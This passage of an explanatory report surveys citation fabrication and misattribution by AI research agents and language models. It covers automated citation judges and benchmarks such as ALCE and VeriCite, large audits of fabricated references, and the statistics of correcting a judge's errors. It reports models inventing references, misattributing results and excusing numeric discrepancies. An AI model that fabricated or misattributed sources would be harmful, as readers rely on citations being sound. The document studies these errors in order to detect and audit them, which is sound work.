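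Of the 85 numbers that the full checker certified, 78 were traceable. However, it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable too (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A failure to certify is therefore a reason for a person to check the number, but not a sign of misconduct.

The researchers also gave the same evidence to Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Of the 52 numbers that both methods classified as traceable, 51 were.

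The sources in this study are the agent's own files, not publications by other people. An agent that confuses two of its experiments may make different mistakes from one that summarises someone else's article. The study offers some evidence that misattribution makes up a large share of the errors. But every agent had its results to hand, so without an equivalent of a closed-book condition, we can't tell whether access to sources made misattribution more common. The study also covers only one benchmark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, that reported "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases inspected, a category that could include both fabrication and misattribution.

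### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would run one current model on two tasks, each with and without retrieval. In the first, researchers would give the model a fixed list of claims and ask for a source for each, so that both conditions cover the same claims. In the second, the model would answer open questions with citations, which is closer to ordinary use, but retrieval could then change the claims as well as the citations.

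The prompt should be identical in both conditions and should let the model decline to give a source. Otherwise, the closed-book model may invent references only because it has to supply something. A third condition, which gives the model a fixed set of relevant documents, would help distinguish search errors from reading errors.

Raters should not know which condition a citation came from, but an invented reference would reveal that it came from the closed-book model. One team could therefore check whether each source exists and pass only the citations with real sources to a second team. The second team would read each source in full and record whether it supports the claim, is distorted by the claim, or does not contain the claim. Claims without a source and sources that nobody could open would need separate categories.

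For the fixed claims, a table of changes would be the most informative result. The numbers in this table are invented, but they add up to the same totals as in the earlier example.

| Citation without retrieval | Invented with retrieval | Unsupported with retrieval | Supported with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 invented | 1 | 18 | 21 |
| 15 unsupported | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 45 supported | 0 | 2 | 43 |

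Here retrieval replaces 18 of the 40 invented citations (45%) with unsupported ones, but only 2 of the 45 sound citations (4%). That would be good evidence that fabrication turns into misattribution. If instead most of the 24 unsupported citations came from claims that already had an unsupported citation, retrieval would have removed fabrication without affecting misattribution.

Models also give different references each time they answer, so some claims would change category even without retrieval. The researchers could run the closed-book condition twice to measure how many do, then compare the effect of retrieval with that baseline.

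The experiment need not be very large. About 300 independent claims in each condition would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate per claim from 15% to 24%. Claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together, so the open questions would require more claims. Distinguishing between rates of 24% and 25% among real sources would take about 29,000 citations per condition, but a difference that small would hardly matter to a reader.

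## Checking a single citation by machine

Raters in such an experiment would need a lot of time. An *automated judge*, a model or program that decides whether a source supports a claim, can check a citation for about one US cent, according to *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). These judges do well on many errors that researchers planted to test them, but they usually do much worse on errors that scholars made themselves.

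### The steps of a check

Most checking systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Extract the claim and the citation attached to it.
2. Split or rewrite the claim if it combines several statements.
3. Fetch the cited source.
4. Find the passages that bear on the claim.
5. Judge whether those passages support it.
6. Record the passages and the reason for the verdict, so that a person can check them.

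**Extracting the claim.** Citation markers are easy to find. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks references in scientific manuscripts. The tool found all 578 citing sentences in a standard test, but only 93% of citations when it had to read them from PDF files.

Telling how much text a citation covers is harder. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark every sentence that belonged to a citation. A program that took only the sentence with the citation marker found 90% of these sentences, and a model trained to find the rest did no better. Onweller and colleagues' pairing rule instead risks including too much text.

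**Splitting and rewriting.** A sentence such as "Evening walks helped older people fall asleep sooner [1], while naps made no difference [2]" makes two claims, and each source needs to support only one of them. In a trial on eight manuscripts, Mocan and colleagues' tool matched citations with the right text 86% of the time.

He and colleagues have a model rewrite the claim before the search. Suppose a paper states, "Since sleeping pills carry risks, we recommended evening walks, which helped people over 65 fall asleep nine minutes sooner (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019)." The model would remove the remark about pills and the recommendation, and write, "The study found that evening walks helped people over 65 fall asleep nine minutes sooner." If the source is cited for several statements, the model joins them with "and" to keep them all. Searching with the rewritten claims raised the share of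 relevant sentences found from 50% to 64%.

Rewriting could also hide an error. The model removes generalisations that it attributes to the citing author, but unjustified generalisation is one of the most common distortions. If the model removed one, the remaining claim would pass the check.

**Fetching the source.** Mocan and colleagues' tool found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and physics, 52% in mathematics and 35% in biomedicine. Of the 421 papers it could not get, 231 had no free copy anywhere, and the tool overlooked free copies of another 113. An audit confirmed that 93% of the downloaded files were the cited paper, which matters because checking a sound citation against the wrong paper can make it look like a misattribution.

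In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text of 80.8% of 412 papers and the abstracts of 94.9%. Their system reads the abstract first and fetches the full text only if the abstract does not settle the question. The abstract was enough in 67% of cases, and the system as a whole was more accurate than any model that read only abstracts.

This design stops checking as soon as the abstract seems to support the claim, so it can miss important details in the full text. If the full report of the walking trial showed that only poor sleepers benefited, the system would never read that part. *SemanticCite* (2025) warns that checks based on abstracts miss caveats, limitations and contrary findings. Evidence can also be missing from truncated web pages.

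**Finding the passage.** Mocan and colleagues' tool ranked the right passage in its top three for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts, but for only 68% when it searched full papers. In Sarol and colleagues' test, the top 20 sentences from an older search method included just over half of the sentences annotators marked as evidence.

A verdict of "not supported" may mean that the source doesn't support the claim, or only that the system failed to find the passage that does. The model in Mocan and colleagues' tool gave the right verdict on 72–73% of 100 biomedical citations when annotators chose the passages, and on 59–64% when the tool found them itself.

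Giving the judge the whole paper does not necessarily help. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model performed slightly worse with the whole paper than with the abstract and ten selected sentences.

Models differ in how they handle incomplete evidence. Sadeghi and colleagues asked several models to judge from abstracts alone whether claims were supported. GPT-5.4 classed 33% of supported claims as lacking enough information, which would produce many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, accepting 34% of the claims for which the abstract gave too little information. The much older GPT-4 was the most balanced.

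A model may paraphrase or shorten the sentences it offers as evidence for its verdict, so He and colleagues' system matches each one to a sentence in the source and discards the few (under 0.1%) that have no match. Mocan and colleagues' tool opens the cited paper at the relevant passage so that a reviewer can overrule the verdict. Reviewers need that option because the tool agreed with the annotator only 71% of the time in the trial on eight manuscripts. Most often when they disagreed, the tool called a claim "partially supported" and the annotator considered it fully supported.

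### Citation recall and citation precision

A checker can combine its verdicts into scores for a whole answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two such scores for its benchmark, ALCE. Models tested on ALCE cite 100-word passages in their answers, so the checker doesn't have to fetch a source or search a long document.

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.
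- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are attached to a fully supported sentence and are not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it.

Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the text *P* supports the sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. If *C* is the set of passages cited for *s*, the recall of *s* is φ(*C*, *s*). A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

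The table applies these rules to an answer with three sentences and four citations. It uses two of the imaginary sources from earlier, the walking trial and Reyes's survey of sleep in old age.

| Sentence | Citation | Recall of sentence | Precision of citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-hour evening walk helped people over 65 fall asleep sooner. | Okafor and Lindqvist | 1 | 1 |
| (same sentence) | Reyes | – | 0 |
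| The walkers fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. | Okafor and Lindqvist | 1 | 1 |
| Evening walks cure insomnia. | Okafor and Lindqvist | 0 | 0 |

Citation recall is 2/3 (67%), and citation precision is 2/4 (50%). Reyes's survey is irrelevant because it does not mention walking and the trial alone supports the first sentence. The last citation scores 0 because the trial, though on the right subject, does not fully support the sentence.

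Both scores are all-or-nothing. If the last sentence had combined a correct statement about falling asleep with an unsupported one about memory, it would still have scored 0. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts as irrelevant if the other citations support the whole sentence.

In ALCE, the judge is a language model trained to classify whether one text implies another. Its verdicts matched those of human raters 85% of the time for citation recall and 78% of the time for citation precision. The averages were much closer: for ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions, citation recall was 75.3% by the model's verdicts and 74.7% by the raters'. Mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average, and researchers can correct a total for a judge's known error rates, but neither shows whether a particular citation is sound.

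The averages also become less reliable when a system uses the judge to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the judge scored highest for citation recall. Recall for the kept answers was 83.9% according to the judge but 79.3% according to human raters. Choosing the highest score favours answers that the judge has overrated as well as answers that are better.

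### Nine kinds of planted error

In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published VeriCite, a dataset that tests whether models can recognise how a citation misrepresents its source. It contains 1,453 citations, of which 504 are correct and most of the rest are deliberate distortions. The researchers took some of these distortions from an earlier dataset and labelled them. They wrote the others by turning questions and answers about scientific papers into accurate citing sentences and then altering them.

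Two annotators labeled two small samples of these citations and agreed fairly well. A machine-learning expert confirmed 83% of the labels they agreed on in one sample and all of them in the other.

Researchers usually score such tests with F1, which combines precision and recall for each label. Precision here is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that label that the model finds. Both differ from ALCE's measures.

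F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 40 citations contradict their sources, and a model labels 20 citations as contradictory but is right about only 10. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 25% and its F1 is 33%. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 scores of all labels, so rare kinds of error count as much as common ones.

Each of the eight models received the citing sentence and the relevant passage from the source, then chose one of ten labels. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 among the models when they reasoned step by step before answering.

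| Label | What the citing sentence does | Citations | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Makes a claim that the source does not support anywhere | 431 | 92–99 |
| Correct | Reports the source accurately | 504 | 78–86 |
| Numeric error | Changes a figure | 85 | 73–87 |
| Opposite | Reverses a finding | 92 | 62–75 |
| Entity error | Changes a name or another specific detail | 116 | 39–55 |
| Tortured phrase | Replaces a standard term with an odd one | 47 | 26–82 |
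| Over-generalisation | Makes a specific finding too broad | 74 | 28–53 |
| Over-specific | Makes a general finding too narrow | 61 | 17–52 |
| Partial evidence | Adds something that the source does not address | 25 | 19–43 |
| Other | Contains an error that fits no other label | 18 | 0–6 |

Apart from the small "other" group, models had the most trouble with partial evidence and changes of scope. They did much better when the source did not support the claim at all.

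The next table gives each model's macro-F1. The last two columns are based on the same answers as the first two, but with all error labels merged into a single "incorrect" label.

| Model | Ten labels, no reasoning | Ten labels, reasoning | Two labels, no reasoning | Two labels, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 (397B) | 42 | 60 | 92 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 59 | – | 93 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 42 | 58 | 95 | 96 |
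| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38 | 55 | 91 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34 | 52 | 96 | 95 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 37 | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49 | 47 | 92 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35 | 47 | 90 | 93 |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 by an average of 13.0 points with ten labels but only 1.4 points with two, across the seven models that could answer with or without it. The models could already tell most correct citations from incorrect ones, so two labels left little room for improvement. Reasoning mainly helped them distinguish similar errors. For Qwen-3.5, it raised F1 for over-specific citations from 15 to 52. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception and did slightly worse with reasoning in both the original test and a repeat.

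In some mistakes, the model noticed the discrepancy but excused it. One source reported 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one, and the citing sentence put the difference at 300. Claude calculated the difference as 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Another model noticed "device learning" in a sentence where "machine learning" belonged but dismissed it as a typo. The people who planted the errors counted both sentences as wrong, although some readers would accept the rounded number. An ordinary program can apply a stricter rule to numbers, as the checker for agent-written papers does.

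Scores above 90 with two labels may overstate how well a model could check a real manuscript. The researchers supplied the relevant passage, so the models did not have to fetch a paper or search it. In addition, almost half of the incorrect citations (431 of 949) were in the easiest category, "no evidence".

### Errors that scholars made themselves

Sarol and colleagues collected naturally occurring citation errors by comparing 3,063 citations with the 100 widely cited biomedical papers they referred to. They found major errors in 18.0% of the citations and minor errors in 21.2%, for a total of 39.2%. This is more than twice the medical average of 16.9%, partly because they counted a citation as a minor error if it was unclear what the citing author had taken from the source. Such cases, which often occurred in strings of several references, made up 13.6% of all citations. Without them, the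 error rate would be 25.6%.

The researchers then tested whether models could sort the citations into accurate, inaccurate and irrelevant. The best model, which they had trained for the task, reached a macro-F1 of 52. GPT-4, which they tested in February 2024, gave the right label more often (65% of the time, compared with 59%) but had a macro-F1 of only 45. It recognised so few inaccurate citations that its F1 for them was 9. Its 65% accuracy was only slightly better than the 63.5% a program would get by approving every citation in the collection.

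Newer models did better in a study by He and colleagues, which used 1,444 citations in library and information science. Three experts labelled each citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The researchers tested 18 judges, nine of them large language models and nine smaller models trained for the task. Rewriting the claims raised macro-F1 by an average of 10 points for the large models and 12 for the small ones.

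The best judges, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, scored 69, but another large model scored only 36 with the same improvement. The quality of the evidence affected the small models' scores nearly four times as much as the wording of the claim did. The test included only 144 citations, and GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it had also rewritten the claims and selected the evidence.

Huang and colleagues trained small language models on 222 of the 250 citations that Smith and Cumberledge had checked in general science journals and, separately, on SciFact, a dataset that pairs short scientific claims with abstracts. Their best language model scored 87 on SciFact but no more than 51 on the journal citations. For citations that the source did not fully support, its F1 was 19–24. SciBERT, an older and much smaller model trained on scientific papers, did slightly better overall (53).

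The journal set had less training material, but this explains only part of the drop, because DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers had not trained for the task, also dropped, from 84 to 33. The journal set also included statements that no outside source could prove, and a judge may struggle to recognise such statements from the cited paper.

A judge can mistake a shared topic for support. Before training, one of Huang and colleagues' models accepted 87% of the SciFact claims, including one that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before the age of six months. The abstract was about sudden infant death but mentioned neither figure.

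| Natural citations | Number | Best automatic macro-F1 | With text selected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarol and colleagues | 3,063 | 52 | 78 |
| He and colleagues | 1,444 | 69 | 75 |
| Huang and colleagues | 222 | 53 | – |

The last column shows the scores when people selected the claim and the evidence. The improvement suggests that many wrong verdicts begin with the search, but the judges still made many mistakes even with the right text. Scores in different rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different labels and models.

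### Following a chain of citations

A citation can match the cited paper and still repeat a distortion that began in an earlier one, as many did in Greenberg's network. In *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built LAGMiD, a system that looks for such problems by following citations back towards the original source.

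Suppose a review cites a later study for the benefits of evening walks, and that study cites Okafor and Lindqvist's trial. The system would first compare the review's sentence with the later study, then compare the study's claim about walking with the trial. When a paper cites many others, the system keeps the ten most similar to the original claim. A language model carries its conclusions from one comparison to the next, then produces an explanation and scores for how serious the misrepresentation is and how confident the model is.

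The researchers measured performance with AUC, the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen bad citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The table shows the results for the language model alone.

| Citation links followed | RED | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 72% |
| 2 | 85% | 77% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% |

Looking one step beyond the cited paper helped, but longer citation chains brought in less relevant material. Following them with a language model is also slow, so the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate its reasoning using the citation network. The finished system had an F1 of 92 on RED and 83 on S2ORC, and was about ten times as fast as asking a language model to judge each citation directly.

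The researchers created the bad citations in S2ORC by adding references to real papers, although they call these datasets "real-world". The added references were to collaborators' work, papers in the same journal, or papers in unrelated fields. This tests whether a reference looks out of place more than whether a sentence distorts its source. People labeled the citations in RED, but there are only 250, and the researchers used 50 of them for the test, so one different verdict would change the accuracy by two percentage points.

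About half of RED's citations are bad, which also makes the system's warnings look more reliable than they would be in a typical journal. On RED, the system caught about 92% of bad citations and wrongly flagged about 8% of good ones. At the same rates, on 600 citations from medical journals, about 100 of them bad, it would flag 92 bad citations and 40 good ones. Roughly three in ten warnings would be false, compared with about one in twelve on RED.

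### Why planted errors can mislead

Some systems perform perfectly on planted errors. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), an AI agent found every citation that the researchers had redirected to the wrong paper, in all three repetitions, and raised no false alarms about the other citations. The errors were not obvious. One planted citation used a paper on correcting a model's loss function to support a sentence about robust loss functions.

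But the agent's task differed from checking ordinary manuscripts. Researchers who redirect a citation know exactly what is wrong with it, whereas scholars' own errors are often matters of degree, such as a missing qualification or a source that supports most of a sentence.

Planted errors can also contain clues that give them away. GPT-3.5 generated the contradictions in SCitance, the dataset in Sadeghi and colleagues' test, by negating real citing sentences. Mocan and colleagues believe the explicit negations inflated their own model's score on that dataset. A judge that has learned to look for "did not" could do well there and still miss a claim that is broader than its source supports.

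The mix of errors also differs. About 6% of all citations in VeriCite contain a wrong number, and another 6% reverse a finding. In Sarol and colleagues' collection, 1.2% misquoted a number and 3.0% contradicted the source. More often, the source was relevant but did not support everything in the sentence (7.9%), or it was unclear what the author had cited it for.

Mocan and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on four datasets and gave it the relevant evidence each time. It could answer "partially supported", but the datasets had no such label. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy twice, counting this answer first as "supported" and then as "not enough information".

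| Dataset | Where the claims or errors came from | Partial counts as supported | Partial counts as not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Claims written by experts | 91% | 65% |
| SCitance | Contradictions written by a model | 78% | 60% |
| Sarol and colleagues | Errors in published papers | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | Deliberate distortions | 66% | 39% |

Planted errors are not always easier to detect. The model's lowest score in the first column was on SciCiteVal, one of the sources of VeriCite, partly because neither scoring method gave the model credit for noticing a problem when it called a distorted citation "partially supported".

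The gap of 40 percentage points on Sarol and colleagues' citations means that, for at least 40% of them, the model answered "partially supported" where the dataset's label was "supported". The model may have been too strict, or the annotators too lenient. In the early rounds of that project, pairs of annotators agreed on the type of error with a kappa of only 0.31, although they later reviewed and corrected one another's work. The experts in He and colleagues' study reached 0.75 with simpler labels. Careful people would therefore probably also disagree about some of the natural errors that the automated judges appear to get wrong.

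## Auditing citations at scale

An automated judge that often misjudges single citations can still help estimate how many citations in a large collection are bad, if people have measured its error rate. Checking only whether the sources exist is much easier, because software can look up millions of references without reading the sources.

### Counting sources that do not exist

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. A program compared the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed ID, which identifies a paper in the PubMed index, with the records for those IDs. A language model then screened out mismatches that came from formatting, such as shortened titles. The program searched four databases for the remaining titles, and the researchers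 counted a reference as fabricated only if none listed it.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. In a masked check of 500 entries, three reviewers put the program's precision at 91%, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be false alarms. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the program missed.

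The *Lancet* audit probably missed most invented papers. An invented paper has no PubMed ID, so the program could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's ID. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead searched by title for 111 million references from three preprint collections and from PubMed Central, the archive used in the *Lancet* audit. Some real works always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common and treated any later increase as fabrication.

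In PubMed Central, the increase reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. That is an estimated 8,140 fabricated references in one month, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. This method cannot identify which references are fabricated, and its estimate would also include any rise in unmatched references since 2022 that had another cause.

Both groups found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. To explain the delay, Topaz and colleagues point to the months between a paper's submission and publication. But most of the papers in Zhao and colleagues' study were preprints, which appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research agents may have contributed by automating citation. If so, search tools could have increased the number of invented references in print by encouraging more people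 to use AI for citations, even though search lowers the share of references that a model invents. Neither group knows which tools the papers' authors used.

Peer review rarely removes these references. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints containing unmatched references with their journal versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabrications remained. According to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the count.

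### Why the counts differ

Two audits of the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 gave very different results. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers, and its staff confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one paper in twenty.

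Russinovich and colleagues also counted real titles with substantially wrong author lists. This explains only part of the gap, because GPTZero counted some of these too. One of GPTZero's 100 examples is a citation of a real paper that omits two authors, adds another and gives the wrong conference. Under the definitions used here, that is a bibliographic error.

False alarms are also common. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and checked each paper's suspicious references by hand, stopping at the first fabrication. Of the 2,950 papers with a suspicious reference, only 295 contained a fabricated one, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Among papers with a single suspicious reference, 5% had a fabrication, compared with 61% of those with four. Errors in reading the PDFs caused many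 of the isolated warnings. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, likewise reports that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes or valid variants.

False alarms accounted for the entire result of one study. The first version of İlter (2026), *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to a source. The program that checked them had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces broke identifiers by joining them to the words that followed. It had also treated pieces of tables as references and extracted no references from 16 papers.

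For the second version, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful ones with an AI assistant. Only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, and none of them was among the 939 that the first version had flagged. Two of the 13 carried the correct identifier of the real paper they distorted, so checking the identifier alone would not have caught them. İlter also kept "not found" separate from "not checked", because a database that fails to respond provides no evidence that a paper is missing.

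| Audit | Papers | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, 2025 | 0.2% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | A computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | About 5% (at least two) |
| İlter | 50 surveys of language models | 8% |

Because the definitions and methods differ, the table is a poor guide to which field has the biggest problem.

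### Designing an audit of support

At one cent per citation, an automated judge could check all 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit for about $1 million. Getting the full texts and dealing with wrong verdicts would be harder than covering that cost. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of sound citations, it would produce millions of false positives. For most purposes, a well-chosen sample checked partly by people is more useful.

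Suppose a company wants to know how often its research agent cites sources that do not support its claims. The auditors have four main decisions to make:

1. **Population.** They might choose all citations in the 8,000 reports that version 3 of the agent wrote for customers in October. The result may not hold for version 4 or for other kinds of question. They also need rules for how much text a citation covers and what to do when nobody can open the source.
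2. **Unit.** They can draw individual citations at random, or draw reports and check several citations in each. Drawing reports saves work because an auditor reads each report once. But if the auditors check ten citations per report, a citation in a report with 20 has a one-in-two chance of selection, and one in a report with 100 has a one-in-ten chance. They therefore have to weight each report's result by its number of citations.
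3. **Strata.** If 5% of the reports are about medicine, a random sample of 115 would include only about six. Auditors who want a separate figure for medicine can draw 50 medical reports, then give medicine a weight of 5% in the overall result.
4. **Human checks.** People should judge a random subset without seeing the automated judge's verdicts. A sample that a detector chose, like the one in Wiki Education's review, can't give a rate for all articles.

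### How many citations to check

If citations succeed or fail independently, the number needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected error rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate near 17%, the average for medical journals, and a margin of three percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.0009, or about 600.

Citations in the same report are usually not independent. A report on a poorly documented subject may have many bad citations, so the tenth citation from it adds less information than the first one from a new report. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are scattered at random across reports and 1 if every report is entirely good or entirely bad. Checking *m* citations per report multiplies the number needed by the *design effect*:

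Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten citations per report and a within-report correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the auditors need about 1,150 citations instead of 600.

| Citations checked per report | Design effect | Reports | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 603 | 603 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 169 | 845 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 115 | 1,150 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 79 | 2,370 |

Checking 30 citations per report instead of 10 requires 36 fewer reports but adds more than 1,200 citations. The auditors can estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

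Ignoring clustering can make a result look far more precise than it is. Topaz and colleagues collected 24,518 responses in their test of closed-book models, but these concerned only 69 passages. The researchers therefore resampled whole passages to calculate a confidence interval of 50.2% to 60.5% for the fabrication rate of 55.4%. Treating the responses as independent would have given a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points instead of 5. The 24,518 responses estimated the rate about as precisely as 360 independent ones would have.

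### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of unsupported citations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of supported citations that it passes. The flagged rate therefore includes some sound citations and leaves out some bad ones:

Flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for the true rate, a method that epidemiologists use with imperfect medical tests:

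True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee and colleagues estimate the share of correct answers, so sensitivity in their paper refers to correct answers rather than errors. The formula works for either.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 25% of citations, the true rate is (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%. For 1,400 citations, the verdicts would be:

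| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Supported | 110 | 990 | 1,100 |
| Total | 350 | 1,050 | 1,400 |

About 31% of the judge's flags (110 of 350) are false, and it misses 60 unsupported citations. The correction fixes the total number of unsupported citations but does not show which verdicts are wrong. This judge's flagged rate is too high when fewer than a third of citations are unsupported and too low when more than a third are.

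The corrected rate is also only as reliable as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from citations that people have checked. Suppose the judge has checked 10,000 independent citations and people can check 400 of them. The auditors could use those 400 checks in several ways:

| Method | Estimate and 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Use only the people's verdicts on a random 400 | 21% ± 4.0 points |
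| Use the random 400 to correct the judge's flagged rate | 21% ± 4.7 points |
| Use the people's rate, adjusted with the judge's verdicts | 21% ± 3.1 points |
| Have people check 200 flagged and 200 passed citations | 21% ± 2.9 points |

Here the correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge. The third method, PPI++, starts with the share of the 400 citations that people found unsupported. If the judge flagged a smaller share of the 400 than of all 10,000, the 400 probably include fewer unsupported citations than average, so the method raises the estimate by part of the difference. In the fourth method, people would find about 69% of the flagged citations and 6% of the passed ones unsupported. Weighting these by group size gives 0.25 × 69% + 0.75 × 6%, or about 21%.

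### When errors are rare

The correction formula breaks down when few citations are bad, because false alarms then outnumber real errors. The next table uses the same judge.

| True rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 25% | 31% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 70% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 93% |
| 0.14% | 10.1% | 99% |

Even if every citation were sound, the judge would flag 10% of them. If it happened to flag only 9% of a sample, the corrected rate would be −1.4%, which is impossible. Small errors in the estimated specificity also matter much more when the true rate is low. If the specificity were really 0.89 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 22.5% for a true rate of 21.4%, but 2.4% for a true rate of 1%.

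Random human checks aren't enough on their own. At the rate of fabrication İlter found, 600 randomly chosen references would contain at most one fabrication on average. To audit rare errors, people have to check each citation the program flags, as Sakai and colleagues did, and also check a sample of the citations it passes to estimate how many errors it missed.

### Reusing one calibration for several systems

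The correction formula is most attractive for comparing several systems, because auditors could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then correct its verdicts on every system without more human checks. This works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every system.

Suppose 21.4% of citations are unsupported in both System A and System B. The judge passes 90% of A's sound citations but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B writes longer sentences. It flags 25% of A's citations and 33% of B's. If the auditors correct both rates using the judge's error rates on A, they estimate that 21% of A's citations and 33% of B's are unsupported. The correction widens the false gap between the systems from 8 points to about 11.

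*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error grows as *J* shrinks, where *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.7 for the judge in these examples.

Fiedler tested the problem on models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting one judge's verdicts with a shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind (confidence interval 19 to 49). That judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++, with separate human checks for each model, got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, auditors should make weaker claims instead of looking for a better formula. The test did not involve citations, but a citation judge's accuracy could easily vary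 between systems in the same way, since some systems quote their sources and others paraphrase them.

### Keeping a record for each claim

Much of the work in an audit consists of finding out which part of a source a sentence relies on. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that deep research agents should record this as they write. Ordinary logs list an agent's searches and the pages it opened, but they don't connect each claim with its evidence. For the imaginary walking trial, a useful record might look like this:

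| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A half-hour evening walk helped people over 65 fall asleep nine minutes sooner on average. |
| Source | Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019, with the paper's identifier |
| Passage | The sentences that report the result and describe the participants, copied word for word |
| Retrieved | 3 October, with a saved copy of the page |
| Relation | Supports the claim |
| Other evidence | A later trial that found no effect, marked "contradicts" |
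| Checks | The verdict, the date, and the person or model that gave it |

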